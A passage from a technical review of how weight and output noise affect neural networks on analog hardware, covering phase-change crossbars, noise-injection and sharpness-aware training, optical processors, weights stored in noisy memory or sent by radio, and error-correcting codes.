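In these simulations, output noise and coarse converters harmed accuracy more than weight errors did. Rasch and colleagues compared them by increasing one source of error at a time until the total error of a matrix multiplication rose from 15% to 20%. An error in a weight has little effect when its input is small, while output noise stays the same however weak the signal is. These results do not contradict the HERMES measurements, because the simulations compared equal amounts of error, while on the HERMES chip the weight errors were larger than the others.

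Devices stuck at zero conductance did much less harm than devices stuck at the maximum or at a random conductance. Even the most sensitive network tolerated 0.27% of its devices stuck at zero, while as few as 0.02% stuck at the other values noticeably reduced accuracy in some large image classifiers. Dzwonczyk's calculations for threshold neurons had suggested the same.

### Chips and training software in 2025 and 2026

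IBM has since built larger chips. *An analog-AI chip for energy-efficient speech recognition and transcription* describes a 2023 chip with 35 million PCM devices in 34 crossbars. In 2025, *Demonstration of transformer-based ALBERT model on a 14nm analog AI inference chip* reported a small language model stored in 28.3 million devices. Other groups build PCM chips, including the 128-megabit one in *Memristive In-Memory Object Detection with 128 Mb C-Doped Ge2Sb2Te5 PCM Chip*, which also uses two devices per weight.

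Retraining is no longer the only way to recover most of the lost accuracy. In November 2026, Karfakis and Gupta compared their method of transforming the weights before storage with the published results of Rasch and colleagues. They simulated PCM chips one day after programming:

| Network, ImageNet accuracy | Unmodified | Retrained with noise | Transformed, no retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 61.3% | 74.7% | 73.7% |
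| ResNet18 | 56.1% | 68.0% | 67.5% |

The transformation spreads large weights over several devices. Suppose one input has weights of 1, 0, 0 and 0 to four neurons. Multiplying them by a suitable 4 by 4 matrix whose entries are all 0.5 or −0.5 gives four weights of size 0.5. The largest weight is now half as large, so at η = 4% the typical error falls from 0.04 to 0.02. A digital circuit reverses the transformation after the crossbar. Each output then combines four independent errors of 0.02, each multiplied by 0.5 or −0.5, so its typical error is still 0.02.

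Noise training also reduces outliers. Rasch and colleagues found that their retrained networks had fewer extreme conductances than the originals, partly because the researchers gave each column its own scale. This may explain why a transformation that leaves the network's function unchanged can come within about a percentage point of retraining. In the configurations that Karfakis and Gupta tested, the transformation added less than 1% to the number of operations.

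They also tested recalibrated normalization on a ResNet50 without noise training, using coarser 6-bit converters. When they recalibrated the normalization only once, one second after programming, accuracy fell to 7.2% within five days. Recalibrating just before use helped greatly, but accuracy was still 5.2 percentage points below that of the transformed network.

Li (2026) describes a less demanding form of retraining that keeps the analog weights fixed and trains small added modules to compensate for the hardware's imperfections. The paper tests this method on language models, the main focus of recent work on noise training, such as *Analog Foundation Models* (2025).

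Better devices could make drift correction much less important. Syed, Coccia and colleagues (2026), in *Analogue Phase Change Computational Memory with High Precision Reads*, describe an IBM device with a thin conducting film alongside the alloy. During reading, current bypasses the glassy region by flowing through the film, which hardly drifts. The median ν was 0.006, so a typical device would keep about 95% of its conductance over a day, compared with 61% for the older devices. Matrix multiplication on a small array was precise to more than 5 bits, compared with 3 to 4 bits on earlier hardware. The film narrows the range between the highest and lowest conductance, but the reduction in noise outweighs this. Syed and colleagues measured 64 devices in the array and have not yet run a neural network on them.

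A different alloy nearly eliminates drift. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Amorphous phase-change memory alloy with no resistance drift*, measured a ν of about 0.001 for a compound of chromium and tellurium, compared with 0.11 for the standard alloy of germanium, antimony and tellurium. At 0.001, a device would lose less than 1% of its conductance in a day. The researchers produced 16 stable levels in each test device, but they used laser pulses because electrical pulses give less control over how much of the alloy crystallizes. A chip would have to use electrical pulses, and its weights would still have programming errors even without drift.

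## Sandia and Heidelberg tests of how much noise to train with

Joshi and colleagues trained their networks with about as much weight noise as IBM's devices produce, and Rasch and colleagues copied the devices' errors in more detail. In 2026, Jacobson and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States tested two alternatives, training with stronger noise than the hardware has and replacing random noise with a perturbation that moves the weights in the direction that harms the network most. A group at Heidelberg University has studied hardware whose noise level varies.

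### Flat minima and two ways to find them

Training lowers the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. The loss resembles the height of a landscape with one horizontal direction per weight, and training ends near the bottom of a valley. In a flat minimum, the loss rises only slowly in most directions, so small weight errors do little harm. If every weight has an independent error with standard deviation σ, the Taylor expansion used for the exclusive-or network gives

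average loss ≈ L(w) + (σ²/2) × (sum of the loss's second derivatives).

Suppose two networks both have a loss of 0.10 without noise, but the second derivatives of the loss sum to 20 for the first and 2,000 for the second. Noise with σ = 0.02 adds 0.004 to the first network's loss and 0.4 to the second's.

Interest in flat minima began outside analog hardware research. *Revisiting Random Weight Perturbation for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2024) traces it to Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber, who in the 1990s linked flat minima to better performance on new examples. Machine learning researchers have since developed two training methods designed to find them.

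Random weight perturbation is another name for adding noise to the weights during training. It minimizes the average loss over random perturbations ε:

L_RWP(w) = average of L(w + ε).

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which Pierre Foret and colleagues introduced in 2020, minimizes the highest loss within a distance ρ of the weights:

L_SAM(w) = maximum of L(w + ε) over all ε no longer than ρ.

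Finding the true maximum would take too long, so SAM approximates it by taking one step of length ρ along the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. It then calculates a second gradient at that point and uses it to update the original weights. The extra gradient makes training take about twice as long, according to *Efficient Generalization Improvement Guided by Random Weight Perturbation* (2022).

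The two perturbations have very different effects in a large network. For example, a network might have 10,000 weights and a loss that curves in only one direction, with a second derivative of 100. A perturbation of length 0.1 in that direction raises the loss by ½ × 100 × 0.1² = 0.5. A random perturbation of the same length points almost entirely in directions that don't change the loss, so it raises the loss by 0.00005 on average.

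### A bound that favors stronger noise

Jacobson and colleagues derived an upper limit on the average loss of a noisy network on new data. When the training noise σ_train is larger than the test noise σ_test,

noisy loss on new data at σ_test ≤ noisy loss on training data at σ_train + h(‖w‖²/σ_train²),

where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector and h is a function that increases with its argument. The proof has two steps. An existing theorem gives this limit for equal noise in training and testing. If the loss curves upwards on balance, less noise means a lower average loss, so a limit that holds at σ_train also holds at any smaller σ_test.

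Raising σ_train increases the first term on the right and reduces the second. If the second falls by more than the first rises, training with more noise than the test uses lowers the limit. A lower limit does not prove that the network gets better, because the true loss may be far below the limit.

It probably does here. For k weights and n training examples, the second term is close to

√[(k/4n) × ln(1 + ‖w‖²/(kσ_train²))].

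The Sandia experiments used about 11 million weights and 50,000 images. If the largest weight is five times the typical one, raising the training noise from 5% to 8% of the largest weight lowers this term from about 12.5 to 10.5. Both values are more than twice 4.6, the loss of a network that guesses at random among 100 categories. The bound is a reason to try stronger noise, but only experiments can show whether it helps.

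### Matched and stronger noise compared

Jacobson and colleagues trained ResNet-18, an image classifier, on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. At each level of training noise they trained three networks from different random starting points, and they tested each network with ten draws of weight noise. The noise was additive and Gaussian. They scaled it by the largest weight in each filter, the group of weights that produces one output channel, so their σ is close to the relative noise level η. (Their formula makes the variance proportional to the largest weight. But they also say that rescaling the weights cannot reduce the noise, which is true only if the standard deviation is proportional to it.)

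The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Training noise | No test noise | 2% test noise | 3% | 5% | 7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.3 | 77.2 | 72.0 | 56.2 | 47.1 |
| 2% | 78.9 | 77.6 | 75.8 | 67.1 | 50.1 |
| 3% | 79.0 | 77.6 | 75.8 | 68.0 | 52.6 |
| 5% | 78.7 | 77.7 | 76.3 | 70.4 | 56.6 |
| 6% | 78.0 | 77.2 | 76.0 | 71.0 | 59.3 |
| 7% | 77.2 | 76.3 | 75.2 | 70.5 | 59.4 |
| 8% | 77.1 | 76.2 | 75.2 | 71.0 | 61.4 |

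Without noise training, accuracy falls from 79.3% to 56.2% at 5% test noise and to 47.1% at 7%. The best noise-trained networks reach 71.0% and 61.4% at those noise levels, but lose one to two points of accuracy on clean weights.

Most of this gain comes from matched noise. At 5% test noise, matched training adds 14.2 points and stronger training noise adds another 0.6; at 7%, they add 12.3 and 2.0. At 2% test noise, the best setting beats matched noise by only 0.01 points, far less than the differences between the three trained networks. The results therefore refine more than contradict the IBM finding, from devices with an η of 3.8%, that matched noise is about best.

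Training with too little noise reduces accuracy more than training with too much. At 5% test noise, a network trained with 2% noise reaches 67.1% accuracy, while one trained with 8% reaches 71.0%. An engineer who is unsure how noisy a chip will be should therefore train with more noise rather than less. The best level for very noisy hardware may be above 8%, which was the highest constant noise level in the table.

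Results on Tiny ImageNet, a harder set of small photographs, suggest that training with stronger noise helps by keeping networks from fitting their training images too closely. At 5% test noise, networks trained with 5% noise correctly classified 78.8% of the training images and 48.5% of new images. Networks trained with 8% noise correctly classified fewer of the training images (68.5%) but more of the new ones (54.3%).

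All these accuracies are probably a little too high, because Jacobson and colleagues saved each network at the point in training when its accuracy with noise was highest on the test images. A manufacturer would have to choose which version to keep without seeing the test results.

### Why the worst-case method fails at large noise

SAM did better than random noise when the test noise was small and much worse when it was large. The next table gives each method's best accuracy on CIFAR-100. "Ramped" means the perturbation started at zero and grew during training.

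| Training method | 2% test noise | 3% | 5% | 7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.2 | 72.0 | 56.2 | 47.1 |
| Random noise, constant | 77.7 | 76.3 | 71.0 | 61.4 |
| Random noise, ramped | 78.3 | 77.0 | 72.4 | 65.3 |
| SAM, constant | 79.1 | 76.8 | 66.5 | 53.6 |
| SAM, ramped | 79.5 | 77.6 | 68.1 | 60.2 |

At small noise, SAM leads largely because its networks are more accurate with clean weights, reaching 81.2%. Noise lowers their accuracy about as much as it lowers that of the other networks.

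The best ρ stayed at 0.2 to 0.3 for every noise level, even though stronger random noise in training helps when test noise is large. At ρ = 0.8, accuracy under 7% noise fell to 19%. Jacobson and colleagues attribute this to a vanishing gradient. SAM's perturbation follows the steepest direction, so it quickly drives training towards flat parts of the loss landscape, where gradients are small and the weights hardly move. These regions can still have a high loss, and a strongly perturbed network gets stuck in one before it has learned much. Measured gradients were much smaller in SAM training than in training with random noise, and the weights traveled a much shorter distance, which supports this explanation.

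With SAM, accuracy under noise peaks and then declines as training continues, whatever the value of ρ. With strong random noise during training, it levels off instead. By the end of training, the gradient at a randomly perturbed point is almost at right angles to the ordinary gradient, but SAM's gradient still points partly along it. SAM therefore keeps pushing the weights towards the sharper minimum that ordinary training would find.

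Ramping up the noise helps because the vanishing gradient does the most damage early in training, when the updates are largest. In the better of two schedules, the standard deviation of the noise rises linearly to its maximum. The best ramp took a little over half of training for random noise and about a quarter for SAM. Ramping raised SAM's best ρ from 0.3 to 1.0. Murray and Edwards, in Edinburgh, had instead reduced their noise towards the end of training. In the Sandia schedule, the penalty on sensitivity is strongest as the weights settle to their final values.

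The advantage of ramping depends on the network. At 7% test noise, ramping raised the accuracy of a noise-trained ResNet-50 from 64.9% to 69.4%, but it raised the accuracy of a wide, shallow network only from 66.2% to 67.2%. The exact shape of the noise distribution mattered less. When the test errors followed a Laplace distribution, which produces more large errors than a Gaussian, networks trained with Gaussian noise came within about half a percentage point of the accuracy of those trained with Laplace noise.

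### Simulated flash and resistive memory

Jacobson and colleagues then simulated the measured programming errors of two memory types. The total weight error was about ten times as large in ReRAM as in a type of flash memory called SONOS.

| Training method | ReRAM | Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 65.6% | 79.3% |
| Random noise, best constant level | 74.0% | 79.0% |
| Random noise, ramped | 74.3% | 78.9% |
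| SAM, best constant ρ | 68.4% | 80.3% |
| SAM, ramped | 66.2% | 80.8% |

On flash, the errors did not reduce the ordinary network's accuracy, so noise training had no loss to correct and made accuracy slightly worse. SAM was more accurate because it makes better classifiers in general. On ReRAM, training with random noise raised accuracy by more than eight points. Ramping made SAM worse there, so ramping is not a reliable way to handle large errors.

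Mordido, Henwood and colleagues (2022) were more favorable to SAM in an earlier study, *SAMSON*. They recommended sharpness-aware training because it needs no measurements of the hardware. They also modified SAM, because its measure of sharpness can change when one layer's weights are doubled and the next layer's are halved, although a crossbar would store the same conductances. Their version adjusts each weight's perturbation to the weight's size and to the largest weight in the layer. Combined with tight limits on the weights, it tolerated proportional noise better than SAM or Joshi's additive noise training did, at noise levels of up to 40%.

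The comparison with noise training was uneven, however. Mordido and colleagues set the additive training noise to 3.8% of the largest weight, the level Joshi's team had measured. With weights clipped at two standard deviations, that is about 8% of a typical weight, a fifth of the strongest noise in the test. The Sandia results show how much accuracy a network can lose from such a mismatch.

### Layer by layer

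The Heidelberg group mostly adds noise to the outputs of layers, not to the weights. Output noise can represent the combined effect of weight errors, amplifiers and converters, but it affects training differently. Suppose a neuron's sum is 2 and its output noise has a standard deviation of 1. If training doubles the weights, the sum becomes 4 and the noise stays at 1. Under weight noise with a fixed η, the noise would also double.

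Networks can become tolerant to additive output noise by growing larger weights. In *Walking Noise*, training with this noise and batch normalization produced weights 13 to 51 times as large, on average, as those in networks whose weights were limited to 1. Tolerance gained this way is little evidence of tolerance to weight noise.

To find out which layers are vulnerable, the Heidelberg researchers added noise to one layer at a time. They measured the midpoint noise level, at which accuracy has fallen halfway to random guessing. For a ten-category classifier that is 70% accurate without noise, the midpoint is the noise level that lowers accuracy to 40%. In networks with batch normalization, the first and last layers tolerated less noise than those in between. *Hardware-Aware Model Design and Training of Silicon-based Analog Neural Networks* (2026) reports that analog distortion, by contrast,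 did more harm in any of the first three layers than in the last. Which layers are most sensitive therefore needs to be measured for each network and type of error.

A designer can use such measurements to decide which layers to run several times and average. In a test with strong noise in every layer, a digit classifier reached 68.2% accuracy when each layer ran twice. Accuracy rose to 87.1% when the total number of runs stayed the same but sensitive layers got more of them. The same change raised the accuracy of LeNet-5, a small image classifier, from 57.2% to 62.4%. Averaging works only for noise that changes between runs.

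### When the noise level varies

Training noise of a fixed size works best when the hardware has the same noise level, but that level can change with temperature and age and from one chip to the next. Wang, Borras and colleagues (2025), in *Variance-Aware Noisy Training*, therefore draw a new noise level for every training image:

1. Measure the hardware's usual noise level, σ_train.
2. For each image, draw a level σ_var from a normal distribution with mean α × σ_train and standard deviation θ.
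3. Add noise of that level to every layer's outputs in the forward pass.

They found that α = 0.45 and θ ≈ 0.4 × σ_train worked well. If the usual noise level is 1, the drawn levels average 0.45, and only about one image in twelve gets noise above 1. The method trains the network on a range of noise levels instead of simply raising the noise.

Their score is the area under the curve of accuracy against noise level, from 0.1 to 3.0, as a percentage of the area for an ideal set of networks, each trained for the exact noise level at which it is tested. The new method raised the score from 72.3% to 97.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 38.5% to 89.9% on Tiny ImageNet. Accuracy at the usual noise level stayed about the same.

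The gain depends on the wide test range. For hardware with a usual noise level of 0.5, the range extends to six times that level, and a chip whose noise varies by a fifth would benefit far less. For a usual level of 0.3, the CIFAR-10 score rose only from 48.1% to 51.8%. The Sandia experiments also suggest that matched training doesn't quite give the best possible result at each level, at least for weight noise, although Wang and colleagues assume it does.

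Neither SAM nor rounding to 4 bits protected LeNet-5 as well as noise training did. In the group's earlier paper, *On Hardening DNNs against Noisy Computations*, Wang, Borras and colleagues studied rounding more closely. They found that rounding to 8 bits with very coarse steps raised LeNet-5's midpoint noise level from 0.29 to 1.7 but sharply reduced its accuracy without noise.

These results all came from simulations. In *Beyond Noise*, Summ, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried the method on BrainScaleS-2, an analog chip from Heidelberg, which they warmed from 40 to 90 °C with a heat gun. They separated each neuron's fixed error from its random noise. Heat reduced the random noise but reduced the signal slightly more. The fixed errors changed by a different amount in each neuron and caused most of the loss in signal quality.

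Varying the training noise therefore helped only partly, because it prepares a network for random errors of different sizes, not for a particular shift in one neuron. On a task with ten spoken words, varying the noise worked modestly better than ordinary noise training, mainly when the chip was far from its calibration temperature. Training with the chip itself in the forward pass generally worked best, and recalibrating near the expected temperature also helped. Both methods require work on every chip, as Edinburgh's EPSILON did, and the researchers tested only one chip.

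### Noise models without usable derivatives

More realistic simulators can include fixed errors, voltage losses and converters, but training needs derivatives, and some of these effects have no useful ones. If a converter rounds to multiples of 0.1, changing a value from 0.43 to 0.44 leaves the result at 0.4. The derivative is zero, so it gives no indication of which way to move the weights.

Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem in *Extending Straight-Through Estimation for Robust Neural Networks on Analog CIM Hardware* by using the simulator only in the forward pass. For each layer, they calculate the clean output, say 0.60, and the simulated output, say 0.534. They add the difference of −0.066 to the clean output but treat it as a constant, so the next layer receives 0.534 while the backward pass uses the derivatives of the clean layer. Engineers already use this method,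 called a straight-through estimator, to train networks for rounding.

The method raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by up to 5.3 percentage points over standard noise-aware training. A training step took 0.61 seconds, compared with 1.17 seconds when derivatives were calculated through the whole simulator, and peak memory use was 38% lower. A small language model barely learned when trained with derivatives through the simulator. That failure is probably specific to this simulator, because Rasch and colleagues trained successfully with noisy weights in the backward pass.

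Feng and colleagues argue that the shortcut's clean derivative is right on average if the part it leaves out averages to zero. Under proportional noise that part does not average to zero, so training can miss the weights with the lowest average error, as it did in the earlier example with a single weight. A designer could reduce this problem by keeping exact derivatives for simple weight noise and using the shortcut only for effects such as rounding.

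## Optical networks, and weights stored or sent through noisy media

Some analog hardware computes with light instead of electric current. Optical components do the multiplication and addition, and detectors turn the results back into electrical signals. The weights have errors, as on a crossbar, and fluctuations in the light sources and detectors also add noise to the neurons. Even a digital network's weights can become noisy if they are stored in unreliable memory or sent over a radio link before a computer uses them.

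### Noise in an optical experiment

In *Fundamental aspects of noise in analog-hardware neural networks* (2019), Semenova, Porte and colleagues based their noise model on an optical network their group had built. They measured each component separately and found four kinds of noise. Like weight noise, the noise in a neuron's output can be additive or proportional. Either kind can be independent, with a different error for each neuron, or correlated, with the same error for a whole layer.

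| Source | Size | Across neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Laser | Proportional | Correlated |
| Light modulator, which sets the brightness of each pixel | Proportional, stronger than the laser's | Correlated |
| Light modulator | Additive | Independent |
| Camera | Proportional | Independent |
| Output detector | Additive | Independent |

The simulations used noise levels based on these measurements. The standard deviation was about 0.014 for additive noise (with signals between 0 and 1) and 4.5% of the signal for proportional noise.

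Proportional noise in a neuron's output is equivalent to weight noise that changes all of the neuron's outgoing weights by the same percentage. If the output is 3% too high, the next layer receives the same signals as if each of those weights were 3% too large.

### How noise passes from layer to layer

Suppose each layer adds noise with variance q and multiplies the variance it receives by a factor a, the noise gain. The variance after layer n is then

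vₙ = a × vₙ₋₁ + q.

The variance starts at q and becomes q(1 + a) after two layers and q(1 + a + a²) after three. If a is below 1, it never exceeds q/(1 − a). The table gives the variance as a multiple of q.

| Noise gain | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 10 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 | none |
| 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 4.75 | 113 | none |

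The noise gain depends on the weights, the slope of the activation function and how correlated the errors are. Take a neuron with a slope of 1 and 100 incoming weights of 0.1. Independent errors partly cancel, so the neuron multiplies their variance by the sum of the squared weights, 100 × 0.1² = 1. If all the inputs have the same error, the neuron multiplies its variance by the square of the summed weights, (100 × 0.1)² = 100. This shared error would cancel completely if half the weights were −0.1, but many optical networks allow only positive weights.

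Semenova and colleagues simulated such a network in 2019, using linear neurons and two hidden layers of 200 neurons each. Each neuron averaged the outputs of the previous layer, which nearly removed the hidden neurons' independent noise but left the correlated noise unchanged. They measured the signal-to-noise ratio, defined as the average output divided by its standard deviation. The whole network's ratio was more than half that of a single noisy neuron. It took about 20 layers for the ratio to fall to half that of a network with one hidden layer.

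The single input neuron was a weak point because it fed every neuron in the next layer, so its independent noise became correlated noise in that layer. Using ten or more copies of it improved the signal-to-noise ratio by about 30%.

Semenova, Larger and Brunner (2021), in *Understanding and mitigating noise in trained deep neural networks*, extended the analysis to nonlinear neurons. When each neuron averages the layer before it, the gain for noise from earlier layers is roughly the square of the activation function's slope. They concluded that noise does not accumulate if the slope stays below 1. In a simulated network with a maximum slope of 1.5, the variance grew quickly over the first layers and then leveled off, because a sigmoid neuron's output can't leave the range from 0 to 1. Such a limit does not always keep a network useful, since the error rate of Stanford's threshold networks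 also had a limit, but at 50%, the same as random guessing.

A slope below 1 also doesn't guarantee that noise fades if the weights are large. For trained weights, the formula multiplies the average squared slope by the sum of a neuron's squared incoming weights. The standard sigmoid has a maximum slope of 0.25, so independent noise is sure to fade only if the squared weights sum to less than 16.

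Semenova and colleagues tested the formula on three networks, one trained to recognize digits, one to recognize clothing and one to predict a chaotic signal. Its predictions closely matched the simulated noise at the outputs, although it used only statistics of the weights and signals. A designer could therefore estimate the noise of planned hardware from a similar network trained in software.

Feedback can reduce earlier errors on each pass if the noise gain is below 1. *Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization* describes a 2025 machine that sends signals around a loop, at about 20 nanoseconds per pass, until they settle on a stable value. With a noise gain of 0.5, 3% of an early error's variance would remain after five passes. However, each pass adds new noise, and a constant error in the optics would shift the value the loop settles on.

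### Noise in classifiers

A classification is correct whenever the correct class has the largest output, so a low signal-to-noise ratio does not always mean low accuracy. In *Impact of white noise in artificial neural networks trained for classification*, Semenova and Brunner (2024) added noise to a digit classifier with 20 hidden neurons and a test accuracy of 95.2%. Accuracy barely changed until the noise's standard deviation exceeded 0.2, more than four times that of the strongest noise in the optical experiment.

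Additive noise in the output layer had almost no effect, while additive noise in the hidden layer did the most harm. This is the opposite of the earlier finding that noise in the last layer matters most, but this result concerns which output is largest, while the earlier one concerns the output's exact value. Adding 0.3 to outputs of 0.9 and 0.1 doesn't change which is larger, but adding 0.3 to a steering angle makes the angle wrong by 0.3.

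They tested two remedies they had introduced for untrained networks in *Noise mitigation strategies in physical feedforward neural networks* (2022). The first, pooling, averages several copies of each hidden neuron to reduce independent noise. With ten copies, the classifier tolerated noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.5.

The other remedy, a "ghost neuron", removes correlated additive noise. It sits in the noisy layer but receives no signal, so its output contains only the noise. Suppose three hidden neurons feed an output through weights of 0.8, −0.3 and 0.4, which sum to 0.9. If correlated noise adds 0.1 to each neuron's value, the output rises by 0.09. A ghost neuron with the same error and a weight of −0.9 subtracts 0.09, which cancels the noise.

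Semenova and Brunner tried three versions:

- With every ghost weight set to −1, the ghost neuron did not help.
- With the weights set by the rule above, it removed the noise but lowered accuracy by a constant amount, because a sigmoid neuron with no input outputs 0.5 instead of 0.
- With a large negative input to hold its output at 0, it restored the noise-free accuracy at every level of correlated additive noise.

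A ghost neuron's own independent noise limits how much it can help. With 100 weights of 0.1, the ghost weight is −10, which multiplies the variance of that noise by 100. The ghost neuron then helps only if the correlated noise is stronger than the independent noise. The reference column on a crossbar has the same weakness. Averaging several ghost neurons would reduce the added noise.

### Optical processors in 2025 and 2026

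The review *Integrated photonic neuromorphic computing* (2025) describes one of the largest optical processors, which Ahmed and colleagues built from four 128-by-128 optical cores. The processor reached 86.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and 83.2% when it ran a small language model that judged whether film reviews were positive. It performs 65.5 trillion operations per second using 78 watts of electrical power. This works out to 0.84 trillion operations per second per watt, less than IBM's HERMES chip achieves even in its precise mode.

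Using less light saves energy but increases noise relative to the signal, because photons arrive at random. A detector's count typically varies by about 10 when the average is 100 photons, and by about 1 when the average is one photon. *Quantum-limited stochastic optical neural networks operating at a few quanta per activation* reports a 2025 network whose hidden neurons worked at about one photon each, with a signal-to-noise ratio of about 1. The network still classified 98% of handwritten digits correctly, using 0.038 photons per multiplication. It was trained with a probabilistic model of how the detectors respond to single photons, an extreme form of noise injection.

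Fixed errors can be harder to deal with than random noise. *Approaching physical limits of latent dimensionality in optical computing* (2026) describes a chip that, after 30 rounds of adjustment to compensate for errors, reached 86.7% on a task where the simulation reached 100%. Imperfections in the components that combine and separate the light signals probably caused the gap. In a separate test, the design reached 92.9% on handwritten digits.

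### Weights stored in analog memory cells

A system can store weights in analog memory to save space and still do all its arithmetic exactly on a digital processor. In *Neural Network Compression for Noisy Storage Devices*, Isik, Choi and colleagues (2021) studied phase-change memory in which a cell can reliably hold 2 bits, so a 32-bit weight takes 16 cells. They asked whether one cell could hold a whole weight as an analog value.

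To model the noise, the researchers programmed an array of about a million cells with 31 pulse strengths, using more than 1,000 cells for each. The average and spread of the stored values both depended on the pulse strength. The researchers corrected the average by inverting the measured curve, but the random spread remained. In simulations with one cell per weight, this spread reduced the accuracy of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from 95.1% to 10%, the same as random guessing.

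Their protection methods rely on most weights being small. Suppose that weights lie between −1 and 1 and that a cell covering this range has a typical error of 0.1. Storing the sign separately leaves only sizes from 0 to 1, which can be spread over the cell's whole range, so the error falls to 0.05. If weights smaller than 0.05 get their own scale, they can also fill the whole range, and their error falls to 0.0025. Large weights keep the larger error, but each can use several cells. This requires few extra cells because only about one weight in 2,000 counts as large.

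The table gives accuracy in percent, with each row adding to the protection in the row above.

| Protection | CIFAR-10, 1 cell | ImageNet, 1 cell | ImageNet, 3 cells | Extra bits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.3 | below 1 | below 1 | 0 |
| Separate sign | 9.8 | below 1 | below 1 | 1 |
| Separate scale for small weights | 90.6 | below 1 | 17.6 | 2 |
| More cells for large weights | 94.4 | 66.0 | 72.2 | 2 |
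| More cells for sensitive weights | 95.0 | 68.8 | 73.7 | 3 |
| Exact digital weights | 95.1 | 76.6 | 76.6 | – |

Isik and colleagues estimated how sensitive the network was to each weight by averaging the squared derivative of its log-probability for the correct answer with respect to that weight. The variance formula for the exclusive-or network also uses squared derivatives.

The reported sixteenfold average saving is based on cell counts that leave out the extra bits. Two extra bits fill another cell, so the 94.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 requires about two cells per weight. That is an eighth of the space that 32-bit weights need, but half the space that 8-bit weights need, and 8-bit weights often work nearly as well. The 73.7% accuracy on ImageNet requires 4.5 cells per weight, more than the four that an 8-bit weight needs. Compressing the extra bits would lower these counts, since nearly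 all weights have the same size label.

Noise injection helped only in combination with these methods. With one cell per weight and full protection, it raised ImageNet accuracy from 68.8% to 70.4%. Without protection, the network trained with noise still did no better than guessing on CIFAR-10.

### Weights sent by radio

A self-driving car might download a network adapted to the area it has just entered. In *AirNet*, Jankowski, Gündüz and Mikolajczyk (2021) estimate that sending 15 million 32-bit weights over a standard mobile connection with a weak signal would take about 30 seconds. They propose sending each weight as the strength of one radio symbol, without trying to correct every error.

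The receiver gets y = x + z, where x is the transmitted value and z is Gaussian noise, so this is additive weight noise. The signal-to-noise ratio is signal power divided by noise power, expressed in decibels. At 5 decibels, typical noise is 56% as large as a typical signal, and at 15 decibels it is 18%.

A digital transmission can be free of errors, but noise limits how many bits it can carry. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 5 decibels, the theoretical maximum is log₂(1 + 3.16), or about 2.1 bits per symbol. In one test, the sender could use 1.2 million symbols to send either 1.2 million noisy weights or a compressed network of at most 2.5 million bits.

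Jankowski and colleagues repeatedly remove a network's least important parts and retrain it with noise on the weights, using a larger network to guide the training. Injecting noise only after the removals gave much lower accuracy at signal-to-noise ratios below 20 decibels. They suggest that noise makes the network rely on a few important groups of weights, whereas in the Edinburgh work it distributed the computation over many weights. The type of noise may explain the difference. The Edinburgh noise was proportional to each weight, but AirNet's is additive, so removing a weight that contributes almost nothing also removes a full-sized error.

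In simulations on CIFAR-10, AirNet matched the network's original accuracy at 15 decibels. Two digital compression methods remained well below it at 35 decibels, even though the comparison assumed they had perfect error-correcting codes. AirNet's accuracy also fell gradually as the signal weakened, whereas a digital transmission fails abruptly once the noise exceeds what its code can handle. Digital transmission did better when the signal strength fluctuated and the sender could adapt the code to it, and at an average of 5 decibels it tended to beat the basic version of AirNet.

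AirNet's accuracy improved further when it sent about 0.65 million weights, with extra symbols to protect the most sensitive layers, instead of 1.4 million weights sent once. The extra symbols can repeat a weight so that the receiver can average the copies. A more effective method treats the weight as a position along a spiral and sends the point's two coordinates. The receiver picks the point on the spiral nearest to the one it received. Because the spiral is long, a small displacement changes the weight only slightly. But strong noise can push the point onto a neighboring arm and even turn a large positive weight into a negative one.

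AirNet networks did best at the noise level they were trained for. Training one set of weights on a wide range of levels worked less well. Jankowski and colleagues therefore trained two sets, one for the strongest expected noise and one for the weakest, and sent an average of the two, weighted according to the signal. The averaged weights matched or beat those trained separately for each level.

The receiver can also reduce the noise without retraining the network. An unusually large received weight is probably large partly because of noise, so the standard correction moves each weight towards the average. If the weights have a variance of 1 and the noise has a variance of 0.32, the correction keeps 76% of each weight's distance from the average and reduces the mean squared error from 0.32 to 0.24. In *Denoising Noisy Neural Networks*, Shao, Liew and Gündüz (2021) adjust this correction to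 preserve accuracy instead of minimizing the average weight error, because large weights matter more to the network. ResNet-34 then reached 60% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with up to 4.1 decibels more noise, or about 2.6 times the noise power. The gain for a language model was only 1.1 decibels.

### Error-correcting codes or noise injection?

Error-correcting codes work well for bits because a bit has only two valid values. The Hamming code, for example, adds three check bits to every four data bits and can correct any single wrong bit among the seven. If 0.1% of bits are wrong at random, four unprotected bits contain an error 0.4% of the time, but the code fails about 0.002% of the time. The code requires 75% more storage and a decoding step before the computer uses the weights.

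Analog weights have no gaps between valid values, so if a device holds 0.445 instead of 0.437, the error can't be detected from the value alone. Extra devices can reduce the error but not remove it. In *Towards Robust Design and Training of Deep Neural Networks*, Cordero (2019) tested a linear code that turns each block of 30 weights into a longer list of linear combinations, then estimates the original weights from the noisy list. The code improved noise tolerance by 3 to 5 decibels. Doubling the number of values with such a code halves the variance of independent noise, a gain of 3 decibels, but storing every weight twice gives the same gain.

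A crossbar's columns output only sums, so a circuit cannot decode a weight before using it. Reading and correcting every weight first would bring back the data traffic that crossbars avoid.

Codes can protect the sums instead. In *Fault-Tolerant Dot-Product Engines* (2017), Ron Roth proposed adding columns to the matrix so that the outputs follow a known rule. For example, each weight in a check column could be minus the sum of the other weights in its row, so that the outputs add up to zero for any input. If three columns give 0.6, −0.2 and 0.9, the check column gives −1.3. If a stuck device changes 0.9 to 1.7, the total becomes 0.8 instead of zero, which reveals the fault.

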